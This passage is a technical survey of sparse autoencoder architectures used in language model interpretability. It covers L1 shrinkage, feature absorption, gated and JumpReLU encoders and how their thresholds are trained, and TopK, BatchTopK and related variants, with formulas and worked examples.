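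Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured γ for ReLU autoencoders on a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B. It was below 1, and on the one-layer model it fell further as λ rose, as the derivation predicts. γ is an average over the whole autoencoder, so it cannot show which latents are affected.

Gao and colleagues tested the activations more directly. They recorded which latents a trained encoder activated on an input, then kept that set and the decoder fixed while they searched for the non-negative activations that gave the lowest reconstruction error. In the one-latent example, this search would raise the activation from 1.75 back to 2.

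The refinement raised the activations of ReLU autoencoders on average. It changed those of TopK autoencoders, which had no L1 penalty, by smaller amounts and with no upward or downward bias. Reconstructions improved for both kinds, because any single-pass encoder estimates activations imperfectly. The upward bias in the ReLU autoencoders is therefore better evidence of shrinkage than the improvement in reconstruction.

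### Damage to the learned directions

The refined ReLU autoencoders still had a higher error than the TopK autoencoders at the same sparsity. Correcting the activations did not close the whole gap, so the ReLU autoencoders must also have activated a worse set of latents, learned worse decoder columns, or both.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They froze a trained ReLU autoencoder on the one-layer model and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's activation, without changing when the latent fired. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from training a gated autoencoder, which does not apply the L1 penalty to its final activations. They concluded that the gated autoencoder had also learned better encoder and decoder directions.

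They also compared decoders without their encoders, using an iterative search to find the activations. ReLU decoders trained with a weaker penalty often did better than those trained with a stronger one, even at high sparsity. For describing inputs with about 10 latents, a decoder trained at an L0 of around 100 worked better than one trained at an L0 of 10. This suggests that a strong penalty harms the dictionary, though Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that L0 is a noisy measure for ReLU autoencoders, which often have many latents with very low activations.

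Gao and colleagues found something similar when they kept the encoder. Training a ReLU autoencoder with a weak penalty and then keeping only its largest activations was sometimes better than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty.

A sparsity penalty can distort a dictionary through feature absorption, in which a latent for a general feature fails to fire when a more specific feature is present. In the earlier example of the word "the" in physics texts, one combined column had a lower L1 penalty than two separate ones. Similarly, if a text about algebra contains both a mathematics direction and an algebra direction, the algebra latent's column can combine the two, so that this latent reconstructs the text by itself. The mathematics latent then stays off for algebra. Rescaling its activation can't repair this, because the activation is zero.

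Absorption is not specific to L1. In the algebra example it also lowers L0 from 2 to 1, so a penalty that counted active latents would favour it too. *A is for Absorption* attributes the problem to optimising for sparsity in general. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reproduced it in small artificial datasets where features occurred together. The strength of the sparsity penalty determined whether absorption occurred when the features did not always occur together.

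### Repairs that keep ReLU

#### Rescaling after training

Wright and Sharkey took a trained autoencoder and added a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and decoder. They trained these factors on 100 million tokens without the sparsity penalty, keeping the encoder fixed so that the same latents fired on the same tokens. When they let the encoder change as well, L0 rose sharply.

The results below are averages over the six layers of Pythia-70m. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text. The reconstructions increase perplexity, and the last column shows how much of that increase the repair removed.

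| What training could change | Reduction in squared error | Perplexity increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factors only | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and all decoder weights and biases | 8.8% | 24.1% |

In the second version, the reconstructions in the first five layers grew from 84–89% of the inputs' length to 92–98%. The decoder columns turned only slightly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.983 to their original directions.

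Multiplying by a scale factor is a poor way to correct an error that subtracts a constant. Suppose a latent has true activations of 1 and 4 on two inputs, and λ = 0.5 lowers them to 0.75 and 3.75. A factor of 1.33 corrects the first but raises the second to 5. The factor with the lowest total squared error is about 1.08, which gives 0.81 and 4.04. Adding 0.25 whenever the latent fires corrects both, so the scale and shift that Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested correct the error more completely than a scale factor alone.

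The learned factors partly matched the theory. In layer 5, which Wright and Sharkey examined most closely, weaker latents needed larger factors, as expected when each latent loses a constant amount. But latents that fired more often also needed larger factors, with a correlation of 0.79 between the factor and the logarithm of the firing rate. The one-latent derivation predicts no such relationship, and Wright and Sharkey do not explain it.

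#### Penalties that flatten

Another repair is to change the penalty so that it hardly affects large activations. In the February 2024 update, Anthropic replaced λf with

(A/B) tanh(Bf)

The function tanh rises from zero and levels off at 1. Near zero, this penalty has a slope of A, so it acts on weak activations like an L1 penalty with λ = A. For large activations it is almost flat, so it barely reduces them. With A = 0.5 and B = 1, a feature of true size 2 gets an activation of 1.98, compared with 1.75 under L1, while features weaker than 0.25 still get zero.

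Penalties that flatten for large activations are older than L1-trained autoencoders for language models. *Representation Learning* traces one of them, log(1 + f²), to Olshausen and Field's work on sparse coding. It flattens for large activations as tanh does, but unlike tanh it also has zero slope at f = 0, so it does little to turn weak latents off completely.

The tanh penalty gave Anthropic better predictions from the language model at the same L0, often by a wide margin, but the latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents fired frequently, some on over 10% of tokens. One possible reason is that L1 heavily penalizes a latent that is often strongly active, while tanh caps the penalty for each latent on each token. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a large enough tanh penalty should then have removed these latents, and it did not. The researchers tried a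 wide range of settings without success and set the method aside.

By June 2024 Anthropic was less sure that the frequent latents were a problem. It found that gated and TopK autoencoders, which also avoid shrinkage, had more of them than standard ReLU autoencoders. At high sparsity these latents seemed interpretable, but a TopK autoencoder with k = 100 had dozens that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of those seemed uninterpretable. The update suggests that the tanh results may not have been as bad as they first appeared, at least for wide and very sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) used the tanh penalty again, with JumpReLU in place of ReLU.

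### Where ReLU remains in use

The large current suites have moved to other activation functions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) use JumpReLU for the sparse autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2*. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) lists TopK for both Qwen-Scope and Llama Scope, a suite for Llama-3.1-8B.

ReLU autoencoders still appear in smaller releases and as baselines. The model card for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* mentions a ReLU autoencoder from March 2026 for a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses an older public GPT-2 suite, with 24,576 ReLU latents per layer, as a starting point for a new activation function. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains four designs, including standard ReLU, on up to 500 million activation vectors each. Delisle and Tan trained ReLU autoencoders for comparison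 and had to tune the L1 penalty to bring L0 close to the 64 that their TopK autoencoders reached by design.

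## Gated and JumpReLU encoders

An encoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strongly. A ReLU encoder uses the same pre-activation for both, so an L1 penalty that turns some latents off also shrinks the ones that stay on. Gated and JumpReLU encoders separate the two steps, so the sparsity penalty can turn latents off without shrinking the rest.

### The gated encoder

The gated encoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes two pre-activations for each latent. The gate path produces g, which decides whether the latent is on, and the magnitude path produces m, which sets its activation:

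g = W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate

m = W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag

f_j = max(m_j, 0) if g_j > 0, otherwise 0

A second encoder matrix would make the autoencoder about 50% larger. To avoid this, both paths share the same encoder directions, and each latent has one learned number r_j that rescales its direction for the magnitude path:

row j of W_mag = exp(r_j) · (row j of W_gate)

The exponential is positive, so the two rows always point in the same direction. Each latent has only two more parameters than in a ReLU autoencoder, r_j and a second bias. For 512 input coordinates and 4,096 latents, that is 8,192 extra parameters, an increase of 0.2%.

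### The three-term loss

The gate is either open or shut, so a small change in g_j usually has no effect on the output. The reconstruction error therefore gives b_gate no gradient, and neither would a penalty on the number of open gates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues solve this by using the positive part of g in two extra terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ Σ max(g_j, 0) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(max(g, 0))‖²

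The reconstruction term trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The sparsity term is an L1 penalty on the gate pre-activations. With only these two terms, b_gate would keep falling until every gate was shut. The auxiliary term prevents this by reconstructing the input from the positive gate pre-activations, as if they were the latent activations, and penalizing the error, which rises if a useful gate shuts.

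The sparsity and auxiliary terms add up to the loss of an ordinary ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, so the gate pre-activations still shrink. But they affect the final output only through whether they are positive.

Suppose a latent's decoder column has length 1, λ = 0.5, and the input is a times that column. The best gate pre-activation is a − 0.25, as in the earlier calculation for ReLU. If r = 0 and the input's dot product with the shared encoder direction is a, training can reach this value with b_gate = −0.25, while the magnitude path needs b_mag = 0. A feature of size 2 then has a gate pre-activation of 1.75 and an activation of exactly 2, and a feature weaker than 0.25 stays off. The gated encoder selects the same features as a ReLU encoder trained with the L1 penalty but does not subtract 0.25 from their activations.

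The auxiliary term uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its gradient trains the gate but does not change W_dec or b_dec. Otherwise, the decoder would have to fit both the accurate activations and the shrunken ones, and the bias from the L1 penalty would affect the dictionary.

Running the decoder twice raises the compute for each training step by 50%. Total training time usually grows by much less, because much of that time goes into running the language model or reading stored activations from disk.

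### Which parts matter

On a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, the gated autoencoders had a relative reconstruction bias γ close to 1, so they had almost no overall shrinkage. Their reconstructions were also better than those of ReLU autoencoders at the same L0. To find out which parts of the design contributed, Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed one at a time on the one-layer model:

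| Change | Reconstruction at the same L0 |
|---|---|
| The auxiliary term also trains the decoder | Worse |
| No r_j, so g and m differ only by a constant for each latent | Slightly worse |
| Separate matrices for the two paths | Slightly worse |

The last result suggests that the encoder does not need different directions to detect a feature and measure its strength. Two separate matrices could represent everything the shared version can, so their slightly worse result must come from training.

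The case for freezing the decoder is less clear on larger models. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a variant on Gemma 2 9B that weights the L1 penalty by decoder column length and lets the auxiliary term train the decoder. It had about the same trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity as the original. Because the variant changed both the penalty and the freezing, their effects can't be separated.

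In the earlier tests where Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoders with an iterative search, gated decoders performed slightly better than ReLU decoders at most sparsity levels. The gated encoder also came closer to the search's results than the ReLU encoder did.

### From a gate to a threshold

With shared directions, the gate is equivalent to a threshold on the magnitude pre-activation. For one latent, let u be the dot product of its gate direction with x − b_dec. The gate opens when

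u + b_gate > 0

Multiplying by exp(r), which is positive, and adding b_mag to both sides gives

exp(r) u + b_mag > b_mag − exp(r) b_gate

The left side is m, so the gate opens exactly when m exceeds

θ = b_mag − exp(r) b_gate

In the example with λ = 0.5, θ is 0 − 1 × (−0.25) = 0.25. If θ is negative, every positive m exceeds it, so the gate has no effect and the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU.

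A gated encoder with shared directions and positive thresholds is therefore a single linear encoder followed by the activation function JumpReLU:

JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, otherwise 0

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trace the name JumpReLU to a 2019 paper on defending networks against adversarial attacks, and the function to a 2015 paper. They train the thresholds directly, with no second path or auxiliary term. Each latent has its own threshold θ_j, so the autoencoder has n more parameters than a ReLU one.

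JumpReLU avoids the compromise that the encoder bias forced on ReLU in the earlier example, where a latent had a pre-activation of 0.3 when its feature was absent and 2.0 when it was present:

| Activation function | Feature absent | Feature present |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| ReLU, bias −0.3 | 0 | 1.7 |
| JumpReLU, bias 0, θ = 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |

Any threshold from 0.3 up to just below 2.0 gives the same correct result. Chen and colleagues found that Group Bias Adaptation, their method for setting firing rates, had a markedly better trade-off between error and sparsity with JumpReLU than with ReLU. With ReLU, lowering the bias also reduced the activations, so more latents had to fire to compensate.

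### Training the threshold

The loss in *Jumping Ahead* penalises L0 itself:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active latents)

Unlike L1, this penalty does not shrink the activations of latents that stay on. For a latent with a unit column and an accurate activation, the best threshold is √λ, or 0.5 when λ = 0.25. (The earlier figure of √(2λ) was for a loss with half the squared error.)

#### Why the average loss has a gradient

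On a single token, the JumpReLU threshold θ gets no gradient. If the pre-activation is 2.0, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.51 changes neither the activation nor L0. The loss changes only by a jump when θ passes 2.0.

Averaged over all tokens, the loss changes smoothly. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.51 turns the latent off on the tokens whose pre-activations lie between these values, and a smaller increase affects proportionally fewer tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the gradient of the average loss:

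(E[2θ_j v_j · (x − x̂) | z_j = θ_j] − λ) · p_j(θ_j)

Here z_j is the latent's pre-activation, and p_j(θ_j) is the probability density of z_j at the threshold. The expectation covers only inputs whose pre-activation is exactly at the threshold, and x̂ includes the latent at half its activation, θ_j/2. With this convention, 2θ_j v_j · (x − x̂) is exactly how much the squared error rises when the latent turns off. The bracket is therefore the average rise in squared error minus the penalty λ that turning the latent off removes. The density measures how many tokens a small change in θ_j affects.

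Suppose θ is 0.5, λ is 0.1, the density is 0.2 and the latent's column has length 1. The direction in which training moves θ depends on what the pre-activations near 0.5 represent:

| Source of pre-activations near 0.5 | Change in squared error when the latent turns off | Gradient | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of size 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.03 | Falls |
| Interference, with the feature absent | −0.25 | −0.07 | Rises |
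| Half of each | 0 on average | −0.02 | Rises |

#### The straight-through estimator

Training cannot compute this gradient exactly, because it sees a finite batch of tokens and almost none of them lie exactly at the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, a rule that replaces the derivative of a step during training and leaves the network's output unchanged. If z_j is within ε/2 of θ_j, they set

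derivative of the activation with respect to θ_j = −θ_j / ε

derivative of the active-latent count with respect to θ_j = −1 / ε

When the threshold θ_j of a JumpReLU encoder rises past the pre-activation z_j, the feature's activation drops by about θ_j and the count of active features drops by 1. Training replaces the derivatives of these two quantities with respect to θ_j by −θ_j/ε and −1/ε, which spread each drop evenly over a window of width ε. Outside this window, both derivatives are zero.

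Averaging over a batch of N tokens estimates the true gradient. Each token inside the window contributes the change in error minus λ, and the total is divided by Nε. This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate the density at a point from nearby samples. A window with soft edges, such as a triangle or a bell curve, gave similar results to the rectangular one.

The choice of ε trades noise against bias. *Jumping Ahead* uses ε = 0.001, with inputs scaled to an average squared length of 1 and batches of 4,096 tokens. If 0.2% of a latent's pre-activations fall inside the window, each batch has about eight tokens there. A window one tenth as wide would contain about one, so the estimate would be very noisy. A window ten times as wide would contain about 80, but some would be far from the threshold, where turning the latent off may have a different effect.

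Thresholds also start at 0.001, so the initial window runs from 0.0005 to 0.0015. To keep the estimates valid at such small thresholds, training adjusts log θ, which keeps θ positive. It also sets negative pre-activations to zero before computing the estimates, so that these values cannot enter the window and cause bias.

The L0 penalty gives a gradient only to the thresholds, so the encoder directions, the decoder and the biases learn from the reconstruction error alone. Rajamanoharan and colleagues subtract b_dec from the input during training. In their ablations, subtracting it either made no difference or helped slightly. This is more direct evidence about the subtraction than Bricken and colleagues' general remark about biases.

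#### Aiming for a chosen L0

With a plain L0 penalty, researchers have to try several values of λ to reach the sparsity they want. The same estimator can train thresholds with a penalty that specifies a target T:

λ (L0 / T − 1)²

This works like an L0 penalty whose coefficient changes with the current L0. With λ = 1 and a target of T = 80, an extra active latent changes the penalty by about 0.006 when L0 is 100, 0 when it is 80, and −0.006 when it is 60, so training activates more latents when L0 is below the target. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the trained autoencoders ended close to their targets, with about the same trade-off between error and sparsity as with the plain L0 penalty.

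The formula applies to each input separately, so it also discourages differences in how many latents tokens use. If one token uses 40 latents and another uses 120, their average is 80, but each has a penalty of 0.25λ. JumpReLU itself allows easy tokens to use few latents and complicated ones to use many, but this penalty partly limits that flexibility.

### Problems in practice

#### Latents that fire too often

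JumpReLU autoencoders have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders. Part of the reason may be that their sparsity penalty, like the tanh penalty, is capped for strong activations. These frequently active latents tend to be hard to interpret, though less so in sparser autoencoders.

Latents that fire on at least 10% of tokens made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary in every autoencoder that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained, or at most 78 out of 131,072. But 78 such latents would add at least 7.8 to L0, a noticeable share when L0 is below 100.

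A random sample of latents can easily miss the ones that fire often. The dictionary has 78 of them, so a sample of 1,000 latents would contain 0.6 on average. In a 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this makes the usual average interpretability score misleading, and they explore weighting each latent's score by how often it fires.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives evidence that high-frequency latents reflect something real in the language model. Most are paired with a latent that points in the opposite direction and never fires on the same token. The individual latents change across random seeds, but the subspace they span stays the same. Perhaps the model uses some directions on most tokens, with both positive and negative values. Because a latent's activation cannot be negative, the autoencoder needs two latents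 to represent such a direction.

#### Settings and slow training

JumpReLU adds two hyperparameters, ε and the initial value of θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that their defaults transfer quite reliably to other models and layers when the inputs have the same scale. Rajamanoharan noted in an online comment that a single ε can be too wide for some latents, and that adapting it during training would require a reliable method.

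Others found the original method hard to use. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes runs in which, for about the first billion tokens, L0 barely fell and changing the penalty seemed to have no effect. Successful runs took around two billion tokens. The post also reports that attempts to get the method to work on a toy model all failed.

Thresholds may change too slowly during training, which could be part of the explanation. On average, Adam changes a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, and *Jumping Ahead* trains log θ with a learning rate of 0.00007. Raising a threshold a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, therefore takes at least about 66,000 steps, or 270 million tokens at 4,096 tokens per step. Noisy gradients would slow the increase further.

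### Anthropic's changes

In its January 2025 update, Anthropic kept the JumpReLU function but changed most of the training around it. The sparsity penalty is again a tanh, now weighted by column length:

λ Σ tanh(4 f_j ‖v_j‖)

When a latent's contribution f_j v_j is longer than 1, the tanh is more than 0.999, so the penalty is nearly a count of active latents. For shorter contributions, the tanh has enough slope to give the encoder and decoder a gradient towards sparsity too. Anthropic lets the gradient from the straight-through estimator reach all parameters, not only the thresholds.

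The window is also much wider, with ε = 2. Anthropic scales its inputs to an average length of √d, so this value is not directly comparable with the original 0.001. For d = 4,096, the average length is 64, and the window is about 31 times as wide as the original relative to the inputs. Thresholds start at about 1.1, so the initial window runs from about 0.1 to 2.1.

Two other changes are meant to prevent dead latents. A small extra penalty applies whenever a latent is below its threshold, so inactive latents still receive a gradient. Anthropic found this extremely helpful. The encoder biases start at values that make about 10,000 latents fire on each input, so in a dictionary of a million latents, each one fires on about 1% of tokens at first. The coefficient λ starts at zero and rises throughout training, which gradually reduces the number of latents that fire.

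Anthropic presented the method as a starting point for other groups and had not tested every choice separately. The LessWrong post gives some independent support. L0 responded to the penalty as it does in ordinary L1 training, runs needed far fewer tokens, and the method worked on toy models. The method is available in SAELens, a public library for training sparse autoencoders.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested the method on synthetic data with an average of 11 features active at once. Over a wide range of λ, the trained autoencoders had an L0 close to 11. The decoder columns also overlapped least near this value, which suggests that the autoencoders were not mixing features. According to the post, L1 autoencoders settle on the correct L0 even more consistently in toy models. The same check is impossible on a real language model because nobody knows the true L0 of its activations.

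### JumpReLU in the public suites

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept the original ε and initial threshold of 0.001 and changed the penalties. The main one pulls each autoencoder towards a target number of active latents, T:

λ (2 / T) (L0 − T)²

The factor 2/T was meant to give the penalty roughly the same slope as a plain L0 penalty when L0 is about twice the target T. The printed formula has a slope of 4λ there, while a factor of 1/(2T) would give λ, so anyone reproducing the method should check which version they are using.

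A second penalty applies to latents that fire too often. A latent's firing rate is the average of its on-off values over a batch, so the straight-through estimator can provide a gradient for it too. An aggressive version of this penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had suggested such a penalty but warned that it might reduce JumpReLU's reconstruction advantage over gated autoencoders. In Gemma Scope 2, the remaining latents that fired more often were still slightly harder to interpret.

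*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds that all the models use a version of the Matryoshka loss, intended to reduce feature absorption. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) explains that training uses several nested widths, such as the first 1,000 latents and the first 4,000, and adds up the losses of the autoencoders formed by each. The early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, which makes them more likely to represent broad features.

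The Qwen3-Instruct suite, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced in 2026, stays closer to the 2024 method. So do the JumpReLU autoencoders in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026. Both use a target L0 of 80 or 160 with λ = 1. The table compares the training settings, where warm-up is the period over which the sparsity penalty rises to full strength.

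| Design | Sparsity penalty | ε | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jumping Ahead*, 2024 | L0 | 0.001 | 41 million tokens |
| Anthropic, 2025 | tanh, plus a small penalty on inactive latents | 2 | All of training |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Squared distance from a target L0, plus a penalty on frequent latents | 0.001 | 205 million tokens |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, 2026 | Target L0 | 0.001 | 41 million tokens |
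| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026 | Target L0 | 0.001 | 10 million tokens |

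## TopK, BatchTopK and signed variants

JumpReLU training needs a penalty to bring L0 close to a target. A TopK encoder reaches its target by construction. It computes all n pre-activations, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_dec))

With k = 2, TopK turns pre-activations of 2.0, 0.3, −1.2 and 0.9 into activations of 2.0, 0, 0 and 0.9. It comes from the k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey (2013), which Gao and colleagues applied to language models in 2024.

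### Training without a penalty

TopK limits the number of active latents directly, so the training loss needs no sparsity penalty and its main term is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². TopK also avoids the shrinkage of latent activations that an L1 penalty causes.

A kept latent's activation equals its pre-activation, so the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the pre-activation is −2(x − x̂) · v_j. For a latent outside the top k, a small change in the pre-activation leaves the activation at zero, so the loss gives no gradient to the latent's encoder direction or decoder column on that token.

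Training improves the selection only indirectly. If a kept latent makes the reconstruction worse, the gradient lowers its pre-activation until another latent overtakes it. But if a useful latent ranks just below the top k, that token produces no gradient to raise it. The latent's encoder direction can improve only through tokens on which the latent is among the k largest. A latent that is never among them depends on the auxiliary loss for dead latents to receive any gradient.

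Some implementations also apply a ReLU, which changes the result only when fewer than k pre-activations are positive. With 32,768 latents and k = 32, that means fewer than about one in a thousand. Gao and colleagues use the ReLU in their code but found that the training curves with and without it were indistinguishable.

The researcher still has to choose k, and no value was best on every test that Gao and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small. With a larger k, short text patterns were worse at predicting when a latent fires, but removing a latent affected fewer output tokens. The accuracy of the best single latent on yes-or-no classification tasks rose with k and then fell.

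### The same budget for every token

TopK uses k latents on every token, however simple or complicated the token is. Suppose k is 2, the decoder has four columns of length 1 at right angles to each other, and the encoder is the decoder's transpose. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the two discarded pre-activations.

Suppose TopK keeps two latents per token. An easy token has pre-activations of 5.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first latent describes it almost completely, and the second reduces the squared error by only 0.09. A hard token has pre-activations of 3.0, 2.6, 2.0 and 1.0. TopK discards its third latent, which would have reduced the squared error by 4.

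Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using the same number of active latents for every token is probably not optimal, and that it would be better to fix only the average number.

### Changing k after training

A TopK autoencoder can run with a different k from the one it was trained with. Gao and colleagues kept the trained weights fixed and varied k′, the number of latents that the activation function lets through. The error fell steadily as k′ rose towards the training value, so the largest activations alone gave a usable approximation of the input. Beyond the training value, the error kept falling slightly, as Makhzani and Frey had also found, and then became much worse, though the language model's predictions suffered less.

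Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to k. It may happen because discarded pre-activations get no gradient, so training doesn't correct those that would be inaccurate as activations. In the earlier example with two overlapping columns, v_1 = (1, 0) and v_2 = (0.8, 0.6), the input v_1 gave pre-activations of 1 and 0.8 under the transpose encoder. The reconstruction is exact with k = 1, but with k′ = 2 it becomes (1.64, 0.48), with a squared error of 0.64.

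Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds up the reconstruction errors for two values of k:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the squared error when the k largest latents are active. For k = 32, the second term reconstructs the input from the 128 largest latents, so those ranked 33rd to 128th also receive gradients. This stopped the error from rising at any k′ tested, although the error at k itself was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK.

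After training, Gao and colleagues also replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, but this did not improve the reconstructions. The threshold and TopK gave the same error when the average L0 was below the k used in training. At a higher L0, the threshold did worse, except after Multi-TopK training, where the two were nearly equal throughout.

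### BatchTopK

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the count vary during training. For a batch of B tokens, their method works as follows:

1. Compute the n pre-activations of each token.
2. Pool all Bn values.
3. Keep the Bk largest values in the pool and set the rest to zero.
4. Reconstruct each token from its own remaining latents, and train on the reconstruction error and the same auxiliary loss as TopK.

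The average number of active latents is still k, but a token can have more or fewer. For a batch consisting of the easy and the hard token, with k = 2, BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values:

| Token | TopK keeps | Squared error | BatchTopK keeps | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5.0, 0.3 | 0.05 | 5.0 | 0.14 |
| Hard | 3.0, 2.6 | 5.00 | 3.0, 2.6, 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Total | 4 latents | 5.05 | 4 latents | 1.14 |

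#### Why inference needs a threshold

Under the batch rule, the latents a token keeps depend on the other tokens in its batch, even those from unrelated text, so there is no fixed description of when a latent fires. Suppose the hard token instead shares a batch with one whose pre-activations are 6.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 2.9. The four largest values are now 6.0, 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, so the hard token keeps one latent instead of three, although its activation vector has not changed. In a batch of one, it would keep exactly two.

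After training, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold θ. They set θ to the average, over several batches, of the smallest positive activation kept in each batch. In the two example batches, these minimums are 2.0 and 3.0, so θ is 2.5. The hard token then keeps its activations of 3.0 and 2.6, whatever else is in the batch.

The resulting encoder is a JumpReLU encoder with one threshold for all latents, whereas ordinary JumpReLU training learns a separate threshold for each.

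#### How the count varies

Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on a billion tokens each, using activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They plotted the number of active latents per token for one autoencoder, in which some tokens activated a single latent and others more than 80. Most of the tokens with very few active latents were the special marker at the start of a text. They attribute this to the marker's activation vector containing little information. In GPT-2, the first token's massive activations also lie mostly along one direction, so a single latent could reconstruct most of its vector.

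With an average of 32 active latents, BatchTopK generally had a lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models and degraded their predictions less. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people could interpret the latents, but they expected little difference because the two designs are so similar.

Input scale matters more in BatchTopK than in TopK because BatchTopK ranks pre-activations across the whole batch. If one token's activation vector is ten times as long as another's, its pre-activations are also roughly ten times as large, so it can have more active latents and leave fewer for the shorter vector, even if both are equally complicated. Scaling every vector to the same length would prevent this.

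### Proposals from 2026

#### Penalties before the selection

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) keeps TopK but adds a sparsity penalty on the activations before selection. The paper tests two penalties separately.

The off-support penalty is the sum of the activations that TopK discards. It excludes the k largest, so it does not shrink the values that the decoder uses. The ratio penalty divides the sum of all the activations by their L2 norm, √(Σ f_j²). The square of this ratio is a rough count of the active latents. Four equal activations give a ratio of 2 and a count of 4, while a single activation gives 1 for both. The penalty therefore favours a few large activations over many small ones. It does not shrink them all, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number leaves the ratio unchanged.

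Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the batch. An unselected latent has no reconstruction gradient to oppose the penalty, so the penalty would push it towards zero. In one setting, removing this restriction from the off-support penalty increased the number of dead latents from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

The experiments used image models rather than language models. For each latent, Jacquier and colleagues measured how similar the images that activate it are to each other, giving more weight to strong activations. The table shows this score averaged over latents for ImageNet with k = 32.

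| Image model | Plain TopK | Off-support penalty | Ratio penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Supervised vision transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

Reconstruction was about as good as before or slightly better. The score measures similarity using the same image model that the autoencoder decomposes, so it is not an independent check. Image labels provide an independent check. For the supervised transformer, an average of 38% of the images that activated a latent belonged to that latent's most common class with the off-support penalty, up from 24% without it.

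Both penalties keep the limit of k latents per input but make the exact value of k less important. When Jacquier and colleagues kept more latents than in training, the error of plain TopK rose again, while the error with either penalty stayed nearly flat. This supports the explanation that untrained, discarded activations cause the overfitting, because the off-support penalty changes little besides those activations. When they kept fewer latents than in training, only the ratio penalty helped, since it concentrates the reconstruction in the largest activations.

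#### Attention instead of a fixed count

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, remove k altogether. Their autoencoder treats the input as a query, as in a language model's attention layers, and compares it with a learned vector for each latent. The result is a score per latent. A function called sparsemax then subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

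f_j = max(z_j − τ, 0)

It computes τ separately for each input so that the activations add up to 1. With scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3, τ is 1.4 and the activations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With scores of 3.0, 1.8 and 0.3, τ is 2.0 and only the first latent is active. An input that matches several latents about equally well therefore activates more of them than an input with one clear match.

The number of active latents also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying scores of 2.0, 1.8 and 0.3 by ten leaves only the first latent active, although the ratios between the scores stay the same. Because the activations always add up to 1, they represent each latent's share of the reconstruction but not the features' total strength.

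On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, Wang and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.004 for their design, compared with 0.010 for TopK and 0.060 for BatchTopK. The baselines make this result hard to trust. At widths of 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 and 24,576, the error of TopK is 0.014, 0.059, 0.010 and 0.055, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it falls smoothly with width. BatchTopK's error is also six times that of TopK, whereas Bussmann and colleagues found BatchTopK better at the same layer and width and with the same text dataset. The errors are comparable only if the designs use similar numbers of latents.

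### Opposite meanings on one axis

Without negative activations, an autoencoder needs two latents for a direction that the language model uses with both signs, as in the high-frequency pairs mentioned earlier. For example, if male words lie at +2v and female words at −2v, one latent has the decoder column v and the other has −v. The second latent adds to the dictionary's width but need not raise L0, because at most one of the two needs to be active on a token.

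Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits a single concept into pieces that look unrelated. Their activation function, AbsTopK, keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, with their signs. For pre-activations of 2.0, −3.0 and 0.5 and k = 1, TopK keeps 2.0 and AbsTopK keeps −3.0. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

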